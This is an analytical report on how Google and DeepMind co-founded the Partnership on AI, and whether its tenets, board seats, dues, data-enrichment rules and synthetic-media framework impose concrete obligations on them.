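# Google and DeepMind as founding members of the Partnership on AI

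## How Google and DeepMind came to co-found the Partnership

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members, including companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations, develop recommended practices for artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 at the headquarters of IBM's Watson business in New York. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, joined alongside Google. The founders published eight principles, called the tenets, which every member organisation (called a "Partner") endeavours to uphold. Google and DeepMind have been members from the start, so their record should show whether membership obliges a company to do anything.

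### A year of talks among researchers

The plan grew out of conversations between research scientists at the five companies. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), those conversations began about a year before the launch, and informal talk of a joint nonprofit followed in 2016. Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, had organised a similar effort around 2009 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a study in which AI researchers assessed how likely "super-intelligence" was. In an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, he said the partnership was formed partly because work on the technology's social effects had fallen behind the commercial race.

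Four weeks before the launch, The New York Times reported that the aim was to keep AI research focused on benefiting people, citing four people involved in the talks who were not authorised to speak publicly. The researchers had been discussing jobs, transportation and warfare. The story, which Stanford University's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reprints, also gave a less high-minded motive. It said people in the industry worried that regulators would step in with their own rules, so the companies were trying to design a "self-policing organization", though nobody yet knew how it would work. Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work together on free expression and privacy.

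That account of the motive rests on unnamed sources and the reporter's interpretation of them, and none of the founders mentioned regulation in their launch statements. But it fits what people close to the talks were saying publicly. Horvitz was funding a long-running Stanford study of AI, whose first report came out on the day of the story. The panel behind the report called attempts to regulate AI in general "misguided", arguing that AI has no clear definition and that the risks differ between fields. Peter Stone, who co-wrote the report, denied that this meant no regulation at all, saying "there is a right way and a wrong way." David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, accepted a role for government but complained that policy often lags behind the technology.

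A memorandum was circulating among the five companies at that point, with a tentative announcement date in mid-September. One question still open was whether DeepMind would take part separately from Google, as a person in the negotiations said it had asked to do.

### Why the count of founders varies

DeepMind could ask because its owner had arranged the business so that the laboratory was separate from Google in some respects and part of it in others. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2016 both belonged to a parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind kept its own name, leadership and London base, and it had just become famous in March 2016, when its software beat a world champion at the board game Go. Meanwhile, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was telling shareholders that DeepMind's technology would be central to Google products from search to autonomous vehicles.

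As a compromise, the founders listed "DeepMind/Google" as a single entry among five in the launch release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). In Fortune's *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) also counted five companies, each with one seat on a ten-member board, and wrote that Google's seat would go to someone from DeepMind. But DeepMind's co-founder Suleyman (2016) named six companies in DeepMind's own announcement, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, writing of DeepMind working "with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft".

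Apple further complicates the count of founding members. The founders invited it at the outset and it declined, according to Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) reports that Horvitz told reporters on launch day that talks with Apple were under way and that the company was enthusiastic. Apple joined in January 2017, and the Partnership retroactively named it a founding member, explaining that it had collaborated with the group since before the announcement.

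"Six founders" can mean two different lists. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists six companies, including Apple, and counts "DeepMind and Google" as one. The organisation's 2026 anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists five founders, without Apple or DeepMind. The joint entry matters most for working out who owed what, because Google and DeepMind joined as one corporate founder under two names.

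### Suleyman and Corrado

Mustafa Suleyman and Greg Corrado represented Google and DeepMind. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and its head of applied AI, became interim co-chair of the Partnership with Horvitz. Corrado was a senior research scientist at Google and a co-founder of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. According to the biography that the Partnership later posted, his work had gone into products such as RankBrain, part of Google's search engine, and TensorFlow, software that Google released for other developers. At the launch, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) listed Suleyman among the leaders for DeepMind and Corrado for Google. But when the Partnership completed its first board in January 2017, TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* reported that Corrado represented "Google/DeepMind".

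Their reasons for joining are recorded mostly in one short statement that both men signed. icrunchdata's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* includes it with the other founders' statements. Google and DeepMind, they wrote, "strongly support an open, collaborative process for developing AI". They wrote that the new group would break down barriers between AI teams so that they could share best practices, look for ways to maximise the benefits to society and "tackle ethical concerns". It would also make it easier for people in other fields to engage with the companies' work. Because the statement is joint, Corrado's reasons are hard to tell apart from Suleyman's. eWeek and Conn quoted it as Suleyman's alone, while the Partnership credits the two men jointly, under Google, on its 2026 timeline.

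Suleyman went further in his own post for DeepMind. He too wrote about openness and sharing, but he added that AI's potential for good made it critical to build "new models of open collaboration and accountability around it", and he mentioned accountability again in the closing lines. The joint statement does not use the word. Accountability, which he did not define, was the strongest thing anyone from Google or DeepMind promised that day.

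### What the founders said the body would do

According to the release, members would conduct research on subjects including fairness, privacy, the reliability of AI systems and how people work with them. They would publish this research under an open licence and recommend best practices. Company and non-company members would hold equal numbers of board seats. eWeek reported that the group also promised to make public all its work and details of its discussions and meetings.

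The founders also wrote that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", but this did not bind its members. Quartz pointed out that Google had joined Ford, Lyft, Uber and Volvo earlier in 2016 in the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, which did lobby lawmakers. The Partnership itself has never avoided government entirely. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* it says it aims to be a resource for policymakers, and it has held policy forums since 2023.

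Each founder would contribute "financial and research resources". Xconomy reported that the companies had pledged an undisclosed sum for multiple years. Horvitz told the same outlet that the organisation would nonetheless be "fiercely independent", with board members from outside the companies balancing their influence. The Partnership on AI's home page still lists the companies behind those first multi-year grants, again with "Google/DeepMind" as a single entry.

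On a call with journalists before the announcement, Suleyman and Horvitz said that the Partnership was not a regulator and would not enforce sanctions on a company that violated its ethics, according to Quartz. This was far from the "self-policing organization" described four weeks earlier. It also meant that by accountability Suleyman can only have meant that companies would explain themselves to outsiders and listen to their answers, not that they would face consequences from the Partnership for breaking their word.

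### How the press and the field received it

Reporters mostly welcomed the launch but saw a major omission. WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an NPR story, presented the group as filling a gap, since AI had no industry-wide ethics standards. Parloff thought the companies were aiming at least in part to defuse public fear of AI while they were competing to sell it. SiliconANGLE noted that Apple and Elon Musk were absent.

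Quartz was the most sceptical. It called the group's goals "objectively noble" but could not find out what the organisation would produce, or how often, and noted that it was launching without any studies. With sanctions ruled out, Quartz concluded that the Partnership was "merely a forum to showcase best practices and share information." This was a fair description on the evidence available that day, and the founders had not claimed much more.

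Academics responded more warmly. Hager (2016), in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, called the venture "bold and innovative" on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers in the United States. He argued largely from funding. Industry supplied only about 10% of the money for computing research, a share that had hardly changed in over a decade, although five of the ten largest companies by market value were by then technology firms. He wrote that no industry had taken a similar step, apart from one semiconductor consortium. Horvitz contributed to the post, so it is not fully independent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Vicki Hanson, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, also welcomed the launch, but Conn explains that the Partnership had approached people in the field for comment. Bostrom's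 praise was measured, and he said he found it encouraging that the industry was creating a forum.

### Growth, and the merger of 2023

In January 2017 six people from outside the founding companies joined the Partnership's board, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. In May the Partnership added 22 organisations, 14 of them nonprofits, according to Associations Now's *Partnership on AI Welcomes New Members, Including 14 Nonprofits* (2017). The companies that joined included eBay, Intel, Salesforce and Sony. By 2024 the Partnership had 128 Partners in 16 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. Its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) gives the latest total, from July 2026, as more than 150 organisations in over 20 countries. The Partnership announced eight more in October.

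In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. The merger combined Suleyman's old laboratory with the group that Corrado had helped to found, the two research organisations behind the 2016 statement. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* still lists "DeepMind" and "Google" as separate Partners, with Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, as a third. But it lists Helen King, who joined the board that year, under "Google DeepMind". Anyone who wants to hold DeepMind to a promise it made before 2023 now has to deal with a division of Google.

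### What counts as a concrete obligation

Whether membership bound Google and DeepMind depends on what counts as binding. A concrete obligation here has four parts: a specific duty, clear enough for an outsider to tell whether it has been performed; a named duty-holder, in this case Google, DeepMind or Google DeepMind; a check by someone other than the duty-holder; and a consequence for a breach.

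The launch promises were incomplete as commitments. The promise of equal board seats was specific, and anyone with a list of directors could check it, but it bound the Partnership rather than Google, as did the promise not to lobby. The pledge of money named Google and DeepMind, but the sum was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether they paid it in full. Suleyman's promise of accountability included no specific duty.

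Checks on what organisations do have taken the longest to arrive. The Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public tracker of organisations' actions and a yearly independent report on the results. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," said Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive. "What it lacks is proof." The tracker is due to open to the public in spring 2027, and it depends on organisations choosing to document their own actions. Suleyman and Horvitz had told reporters before the Partnership's launch that it would not impose consequences itself. Consequences could still come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a court.

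## What the tenets and membership terms require

A company that joins the Partnership on AI takes on eight tenets. The introduction to the Partnership's *Tenets* weakens all eight by saying that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its word. The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018) reported that joining involves no legally binding promises.

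Promises without legal force can still be useful if they are clear enough for people to notice when a company breaks them. The table below lists each tenet, with the sixth split into its five parts, and gives a judgement on whether an outsider could tell if Google had kept it.

| Tenet | Operative words | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that benefits as many people as possible | "will seek to ensure" | No |
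| 2. Listening to the public and answering questions | "will educate and listen" | Partly, but the duty is mainly the Partnership's |
| 3. Open research and dialogue on AI's implications | "are committed to" | Partly, since publications are visible |
| 4. Accountability to a broad range of stakeholders | "believe" | No |
| 5. Representation of the business community | "will engage with and have representation from" | Yes, but the duty is the Partnership's |
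| 6a. Privacy and security | "working to protect" | No |
| 6b. Respect for everyone AI may affect | "striving to understand and respect" | No |
| 6c. Socially responsible researchers | "working to ensure" | No |
| 6d. Robust, reliable and secure technology | "ensuring" | Not without a standard of reliability |
| 6e. Human rights and international conventions | "opposing", "promoting" | Only in extreme cases |
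| 7. AI that people can understand | "believe" | No |
| 8. A culture of cooperation among AI scientists | "strive to create" | No |

As for the other parts of the test for a concrete obligation, the tenets assign duties to "we", which usually means the members. They name no one to check on the members and set no consequence for a breach.

### How the verbs differ

The fourth tenet mentions accountability, the word Suleyman had used in DeepMind's own announcement, but only states a belief that AI research and development needs to be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders". Google can believe this without giving any particular stakeholder an account of what it does. The seventh tenet also states only a belief, in favour of systems that people can understand "for purposes of explaining the technology". That kind of understanding would not necessarily help someone contest a decision that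 an AI system made about them.

In the tenets, "seek", "strive" and "work to" are promises of effort. Courts can enforce such promises in contracts, but a judge needs some idea of how much effort is enough. The tenets include no benchmark, so a company counts as working to protect privacy whether it has one privacy engineer or a thousand.

The third tenet is firmer because someone could count what DeepMind published on the social effects of AI. But it sets no minimum, and it leaves open whether a company that publishes some studies may withhold others that would embarrass it.

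In the second and fifth tenets, "we" seems to mean the Partnership itself, since a single company can hardly promise to "have representation from" the business community it belongs to. On this reading, the fifth tenet places no obligation on Google, although it is the easiest of the eight to verify, requiring only a list of directors.

The strongest verb is "ensuring", in the clause on robust and reliable technology. Taken literally, it is a guarantee that any wrong answer from a chatbot would break. No AI developer could meet that standard, so members must be reading the clause more loosely, and each can decide for itself how reliable its technology needs to be.

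### A worked example: the human rights clause

The last part of the sixth tenet looks the most like a prohibition. Members promise to oppose the "development and use" of AI technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights. This might apply if a member sold a government an image-recognition service and the police used it to pick out people from a religious minority for detention.

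If the company had designed the tool for those detentions, it would be in breach on any fair reading, because it cannot sensibly claim to oppose the development of something it is building. Most real cases would be less clear. Image recognition has many lawful uses, and the company could argue that the violation lay in how the police used the software, not in the software itself. It might also have objected in private. The clause doesn't specify whether opposing means refusing a sale, objecting publicly or raising the matter at a meeting. Nor does it specify which conventions count, or whether they apply to a company whose home country never ratified them.

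Nobody has the job of deciding whether a member has kept to the tenets. The Partnership's board approves new members and oversees strategy, but the published description of its role doesn't mention judging what existing members do. If the directors took up a complaint against Google anyway, one of them would be from Google or DeepMind. The Partnership's conflict-of-interest policy, as summarised in its 2024 tax return, covers directors' financial interests in a proposed transaction or arrangement, which a human rights complaint would not obviously involve.

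If the company broke the tenet, other Partners could criticise it or resign, and reporters could write about it. Those pressures are real, but they would exist without the tenet, which only gives critics a sentence to quote.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined the Partnership in October 2018, which was an early test of how the group would use its tenets. The Verge pointed out that China was building a surveillance network with facial recognition, while members of the Partnership promised to protect privacy. Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that countries' approaches would depend on "national needs and priorities" and that the group hoped to overcome such differences through its work. The article did not accuse Baidu itself of anything, so this was not a hard case, but Lyons treated the tenets as a subject to discuss with a new member and did not describe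 any review that Baidu had to pass before joining.

### Joining, and the rules for events

According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page, an organisation may apply at any time, the board must approve the application, and each for-profit Partner then makes an annual charitable contribution. The page does not mention the tenets or include a membership agreement or a procedure for expelling a Partner.

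The bylaws may contain a removal rule. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states that the governing documents are available to the public on reasonable request. But a rule that the public can see only by asking for it is unlikely to worry a company much.

The Partnership on AI (2019) does attach penalties to its community guidelines, which it approved in February 2019 for everyone who attends its events, including Partners, staff and volunteers. The guidelines prohibit harassment and discrimination, including stalking, intimidation and the sustained disruption of talks. Anyone affected can contact a member of staff. The Partnership promises to investigate every report promptly, and it may warn offenders or expel them from its activities.

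These guidelines pass all four parts of the test, although the Partnership keeps discretion over how it responds. A Google employee who harassed someone at a workshop could lose access to the Partnership's events. If Google released a product that violated the tenets, no published rule would require the Partnership to investigate. The comparison is a little unfair, since harassment is easier to recognise than an unreliable AI system and any host can remove a guest. But the Partnership could have adopted a similar procedure for the tenets without penalties, for instance by promising to investigate complaints and publish a reply. Google had relevant experience, because the Partnership based its guidelines partly on Google's own rules for events.

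The same guidelines also qualify the founders' promise at the launch to publish details of their discussions and meetings. By 2019, organisers could hold a meeting in public, off the record, under a nondisclosure agreement or under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The stated purpose was to let members share "with candor". That is a sensible aim, but the confidentiality options make it harder for outsiders to learn what Google and DeepMind said in the meetings.

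### One board seat for two companies

The bylaws included the founders' promise of equal board seats for companies and nonprofits. Each group started with six directors. Google and DeepMind shared one seat, which the Partnership on AI says rotates from year to year.

In practice the seat rotated less often. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which collects the nonprofit's tax filings, lists Suleyman as a director for 2017 and 2018, Thore Graepel of DeepMind for 2019 and 2020, and Corrado for 2021. TechNewsWorld, however, had named Corrado when the Partnership completed its first board. The Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, a page from about 2021, shows both Corrado, under Google, and Graepel, under DeepMind, on the board, possibly because it dates from a handover.

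The filings list Ben Coppin for 2022 to 2024 without an affiliation. He probably held the seat that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, took in 2025, because his term ended as she arrived. The Partnership on AI announced a departure and an arrival from IBM at the same time.

About five years after its founding, the Partnership on AI changed its bylaws to let the board grow to 18 members and to open company seats to companies other than the founders, according to its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The 2024 return lists 18 board members, so Google's share of the board has fallen from one in twelve to about one in eighteen. Horvitz of Microsoft and then Jerremy Holland of Apple chaired the board until 2026, when the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC.

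Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the content of individual projects, a rule meant to stop companies from suppressing findings that could cost them money. Directors are also fiduciaries, so they must act in the Partnership's interests. This is probably the firmest duty anyone from Google has taken on through the Partnership, but it applies to one person at a time and does not cover how Google builds AI.

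### Dues, grants and what Google pays

Companies' dues are legally gifts. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, given without conditions or anything in return, so that no funder can steer a particular programme. Foundations provide much of the rest, and an older version of the governance page lists six, including the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations. According to the Partnership, companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy supplied 47%.

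Losing a large donor would noticeably affect the Partnership's finances. Its total revenue was about $10.2 million in 2018 and $9.0 million in 2024, the two highest figures in the eight years of filings that ProPublica lists. In the years between, revenue ranged from about $6.0 million to $7.7 million. The Partnership spent more than it received in every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before recovering slightly.

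Google's payment is not public. The 2024 return does not name contributors, but it includes a calculation that charities must make to show that they do not depend too heavily on a few donors. The Partnership received about $33.3 million in contributions over the five years to 2024. Of this, $15.0 million was the combined amount that large donors gave above a threshold of roughly $700,000 each. A company paying $150,000 a year would exceed that threshold over the five years. Google may well be among these donors, but the calculation combines companies with private foundations, and the result would be much the same if Google paid twice as much as Apple or half as much.

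The pledge of financial support is still as hard for outsiders to check as it was in 2016. Dues are the only membership term that anyone can verify every year, since the Partnership presumably knows whether Google has paid.

### What Baidu's exit shows

Baidu left in 2020, less than two years after it joined. It blamed the membership fees and its own financial difficulties, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article cites a Wired estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. A $300,000 fee would have been about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, so cost is unlikely to be the whole reason. Experts cited in the article thought that growing tension between the United States and China was a bigger factor.

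In a statement quoted by IndiaAI, Baidu also said that it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewing its membership. Neither explanation for its departure involved the tenets. Baidu did not complain that they had stopped it from doing anything, and neither article reports that the Partnership had asked it to account for its conduct. The demand Baidu mentioned was for membership fees, which it could stop paying by leaving. Nothing in the published terms would bind Google or DeepMind any more than Baidu.

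### The case for a forum

The founders would not have seen all this as a failure, because they had set out to build a place for discussion. Horvitz and Suleyman described a structure with "balanced governance by diverse stakeholders" in a letter to prospective members, reprinted in the Institute for Exponential Growth's *Partnership on AI* (2017). Lyons defended the approach more fully to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018). She argued that a gap between the organisations developing AI and the people it affects would slow progress and cause harm. She also argued that no single organisation or discipline could work out the answers alone, so companies had to discuss the issues with academics and civil liberties groups. At the time, each working group had one chair from a company and one from a nonprofit.

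There are good reasons to have a forum such as the Partnership, but they do not count against having a regulator as well. In 2018 few people could have written sound rules for technology that was changing so quickly, and companies are more likely to admit problems to a body that cannot punish them. Lyons also hoped that discussion would shape "practices, norms, expectations, and behavior", which is a reasonable account of how professional standards often begin.

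Her testimony also says that Partners contribute to the Partnership's decisions but "never individually dictate" them, a line that still appears on the governance page. No published term lets the Partnership dictate to Google either. Its influence depends on persuasion, which a list of tenets or a tax return doesn't record. Only the conduct of Google and DeepMind can show whether they ignored the tenets or went well beyond them.

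## What Google and DeepMind adopted through the Partnership

In November 2022 DeepMind announced rules for data enrichment, the industry's term for the work of people paid to label data and rate models' answers. The rules came out of a project with the Partnership and were far more specific than anything in the tenets. These rules and Google's support for the Synthetic Media Framework, the Partnership's recommendations on AI-generated images, audio and video, are the two best-documented cases of either company adopting something the Partnership had written.

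### DeepMind's rules for data work

AI companies often find data enrichment workers through online platforms or outside suppliers, and many of them live on other continents and have few formal protections. The Partnership held workshops on their conditions in 2020 and published a white paper, *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*, in 2021. By then, DeepMind was using more of these workers, and its ethics procedure did not fit them.

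DeepMind had designed that procedure for experiments on human behaviour. A committee with an outside chair reviewed each study under rules like those universities use, which let participants drop out freely and forbid making their pay depend on completing a task successfully. Someone who labels images for a living is in a different position, because the pay is for the work. Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, the Partnership's case study of the project, explains that DeepMind turned to the white paper because no standard rules existed for this kind of work. Staff from the two organisations condensed it into a two-page document with five guidelines:

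1. Choose a suitable payment model and pay every worker above the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the main project.
3. Choose workers who are suited to the task.
4. Give workers verified instructions or training materials.
5. Set up clear and regular ways of communicating with workers.

The second guideline matters for pay as well as for data quality. Suppose a researcher offers $1 for a task expected to take three minutes, a rate of $20 an hour. If a pilot shows that it takes six minutes, the rate is actually $10 an hour, and the researcher can raise the payment before hundreds of people have done the work.

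DeepMind added two policies of its own. First, it banned mass rejections without reason and agreed to pay workers for their time unless there was clear evidence of fraud. In a mass rejection, a customer refuses a large batch of finished tasks at once, and the workers often lose their wages and get lower ratings on the platform. Second, DeepMind decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers would receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers.

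### How the review worked

A team that wanted to use human data first filled in a form describing its plan. Reviewers then decided whether the people involved were research participants or data enrichment workers. Plans involving participants went to the existing ethics review, while those involving data enrichment workers went to a group with members from DeepMind's responsible development, ethics research, legal, security and data teams.

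The group compared each plan with the guidelines. If a plan departed from them, the team had to give a strong justification or change the plan. The group accepted no justification for paying workers less than a living wage or for leaving them without a clear way to contact the researchers with questions, concerns or technical problems. DeepMind kept a spreadsheet of living wages for the places its researchers used most, and a checklist of what good instructions should include.

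Two research teams tried the process before the rest of the company. Jindal's colleagues and DeepMind staff interviewed and surveyed the teams after the review but before labelling started, and again when the work was under way or finished. Early feedback was generally positive. Researchers found the process efficient and said it made them think about the workers, but they wanted more examples from earlier projects.

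During the wider consultation, some researchers had worried about the cost and the extra time, but DeepMind's leadership concluded that clear rules would save time and produce better data. That may well be true, but because the company believed the rules were in its interest, its adoption of them is little evidence of what it would do if the Partnership recommended something expensive.

### Whether the rules were a concrete obligation

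The living wage rule passes the first two parts of the test, because it is a specific duty with a figure attached and DeepMind was clearly responsible for meeting it. But the figure could be imprecise. Some platforms reveal only a worker's country, and researchers could then use the national average. A worker in an expensive capital could therefore earn less than the local living wage on a project that had passed review.

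The rules lack an outside check. Every reviewer worked for DeepMind, and Jindal writes that the Partnership "is not positioned to audit AI practitioners". The Partnership published a version of the guidelines for other companies without the provisions specific to DeepMind, so outsiders cannot read the exact text that DeepMind's reviewers applied. A research team that broke the rules would have had to change its plan, but the Partnership had not announced what it would do if DeepMind itself dropped them.

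It is also unclear whether the workers were better off. Jindal counts this among the case study's main limitations, writing that the effect on workers was difficult to assess immediately. But Paterson and Hawkins (2022) wrote the same day in DeepMind's announcement, *Best practices for data enrichment*, that the new practices had "enhanced the experience of the people involved in data enrichment tasks". They gave no evidence for this, and neither account quotes a worker. The Partnership said in *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly* that it planned to take account of workers' feedback in later versions.

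This still changed how DeepMind worked. Before 2022, its researchers had to work out for themselves how to treat these workers. Afterwards, a colleague could stop a project that paid them too little, although the tenets did not require this.

### After the merger

The rules stayed in place, at least on paper, after DeepMind stopped being a separate laboratory. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models, that it took steps to ensure that all the data it collected met "Google DeepMind's best practices on data enrichment", which it said were based on the Partnership's white paper. It added that its agreements required suppliers to pay data enrichment workers at least the local living wage.

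The contract clause is stronger than the 2022 rules in one respect. A supplier that underpaid its workers would be in breach of contract, and Google could act on it. But only Google can enforce the clause. The workers are probably not parties to the agreement, and the public cannot read it.

### The dispute at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, supplies Google with people who rate and correct the output of its AI products. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a group called "super raters" began this work in 2023. The group included writers and teachers, who reviewed and rewrote answers from the Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results.

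In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint that GlobalLogic had illegally silenced workers over pay. Levario, a team leader, had circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. He said GlobalLogic responded with a new policy on its internal social channels, deleted posts about working conditions and then told him he was being fired for violating it. In April, according to The Nation (2025), GlobalLogic employees published a letter demanding better pay parity and job security. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine.

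GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters that September. AFP put the number at almost 250 and said the dismissals followed several workers' complaints about pay differences. Outlook Business repeats an allegation that the company had been replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones amid demands for better pay. The timing is consistent with that allegation, but it doesn't prove why GlobalLogic dismissed any particular person.

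In response to the February complaint, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. Google also said that it chose suppliers carefully, expected them to treat workers fairly and audited their compliance with its code of conduct. Hitachi did employ the workers, but the central argument of the Partnership's white paper was that AI developers affect working conditions through the choices they make as customers, and DeepMind had accepted this in 2022.

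No public source establishes whether DeepMind's rules covered the GlobalLogic raters, but there are good reasons to think they should have. Google wrote that "all data collected" for Gemini met the rules, and The Nation reported that GlobalLogic workers supported engineers on projects including Gemini. The Partnership's definition of data enrichment also includes people reviewing an AI system's output.

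On the other hand, Google does not name GlobalLogic in its technical report's account of data enrichment, and some of the raters worked on AI Overviews, a search product. Google has also played down the raters' role in building its models, telling The Guardian, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that quality raters provide outside feedback and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That is hard to reconcile with accounts of raters rewriting Gemini's answers, unless Google was describing a different group of raters.

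If the rules did apply, the pay might have met them in some places and not in others. Futurism gives a range of $16 to $21 an hour, or roughly $33,000 to $44,000 for a full-time year. The top of that range could be a living wage in a cheap part of the United States, but not in San Francisco.

Most of the dispute fell outside the five guidelines. The raters were asking for equal pay for similar work and for more secure jobs. The guidelines cover neither, and they don't mention unions or dismissals. GlobalLogic could have paid every rater a living wage, given them clear instructions and a way to contact Google's researchers, and still dismissed them all in September without breaking a guideline. The guidelines were written largely for short tasks on crowdsourcing platforms, where low pay and rejected work are the common abuses. They gave much less protection to people doing something close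 to a permanent job through a supplier.

### What joining the Synthetic Media Framework involved

The Partnership launched the framework in February 2023 with supporters including Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Meta and Microsoft joined in June. Google followed on 14 July, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*.

The framework divides its recommendations between organisations that build the technology, those that create media with it and those that distribute the results. Google builds image and video generators and distributes other people's videos on YouTube, so at least two sets apply to it. Builders should make "best efforts" to embed hidden signals in what their tools produce, such as watermarks or secure records of a file's origin. Distributors should tell viewers when they "confidently detect" synthetic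 content that someone else made. Each company can decide how confident it needs to be.

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* sets two firmer duties for supporters, who take part in a "community of practice" and contribute a case example or analysis every year. The Partnership states that it will not audit or certify anyone. It asks readers to think of the framework as "a constitution, not a set of laws", although the framework has no equivalent of the courts that interpret most constitutions.

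There is little sign that joining the framework changed Google's products. Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president of trust and safety, said in the July announcement that the company would soon add watermarks and metadata to its latest generative models. But Google had already made these plans public, and its progress report dates their announcement to its I/O conference that May. The framework may have helped Google's staff argue for labelling inside the company or given them useful contacts elsewhere, though neither effect would be easy to see from public sources.

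### Google's case against simple labels

Google's case study appeared in the spring of 2025, at least 20 months after Google joined. The Partnership's post introducing it, *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, is undated but refers to recent labelling plans in China and Spain, which both governments announced in March 2025. The Partnership had linked to the case study by 17 June.

The case is about visible labels, which Google argued can mislead people. Google recommended prominent labels where deceptive content carries a high risk of harm. For other content, according to Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, a label that states only whether AI made or edited something can make it harder for people to judge whether to trust the content.

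Google gave two reasons. The first is the "implied authenticity effect", in which people may assume that unlabelled pictures are real once a platform labels others as AI-generated. If a platform labels eight out of ten fake photographs, the other two may become more convincing than if it had labelled none. The second is the "liar's dividend", in which people use the spread of fakes to dismiss genuine evidence against them, as when a politician caught on video claims that AI made it.

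Google therefore wanted labels to come with context, such as where an image came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared. It had built such features, including "About this image", for YouTube, Search and its advertising business.

This argument is sensible, and the weakness in labelling is real. It also suits Google, which would find it very expensive to identify and label everything on YouTube, and told the Partnership that doing this at scale was becoming harder. The argument supports adding context to labels more strongly than it supports using fewer of them. When a viewer trusts an unlabelled fake, detection has failed, and removing labels from other fakes would not help the viewer spot it.

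The Partnership's recommendations on labeling AI-generated media were very close to Google's own position. In June 2025, *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) drew on the case studies of 18 supporters to recommend that companies use "contextual disclosures (not just binary labels)", with prominent labels for high-risk content and subtler signals for the rest. This suggests that members can influence the Partnership's guidance as much as they are influenced by it. However, Leibowicz and Cardona call the recommendations the Partnership's own and note that the sample was limited, so Google was not necessarily the source.

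Google would have to do more to follow some of the other recommendations. Leibowicz and Cardona want companies to publish regular compliance reports, set up clear appeal procedures, and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. Nobody has to follow these recommendations to remain a supporter.

### One case study in almost three years

The yearly case study due from each supporter is the closest thing in the framework to a concrete obligation, and anyone can check it by counting. On a plain reading, Google owed its first by July 2024 and its second by July 2025, but in April 2026 the Partnership on AI's list of cases still showed only one from Google.

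The Partnership shares responsibility for this. In the post introducing Google's case, it called the latest batch the "final round" and said that the collection was ending in its current format. It also reported that each of the 18 supporters had submitted a case study, which suggests that one had become enough. Supporters faced no consequence for neglecting the duty, and the Partnership seems to have let it lapse for all of them.

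### Using the Partnership as evidence for other promises

On 21 July 2023, a week after Google joined the framework, the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI from Google and other companies. That autumn Google published a progress report, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, which lists joining the framework as progress on two of the eight commitments. One was to share information about risks with other companies and governments, and the other was to develop and deploy ways for people to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated.

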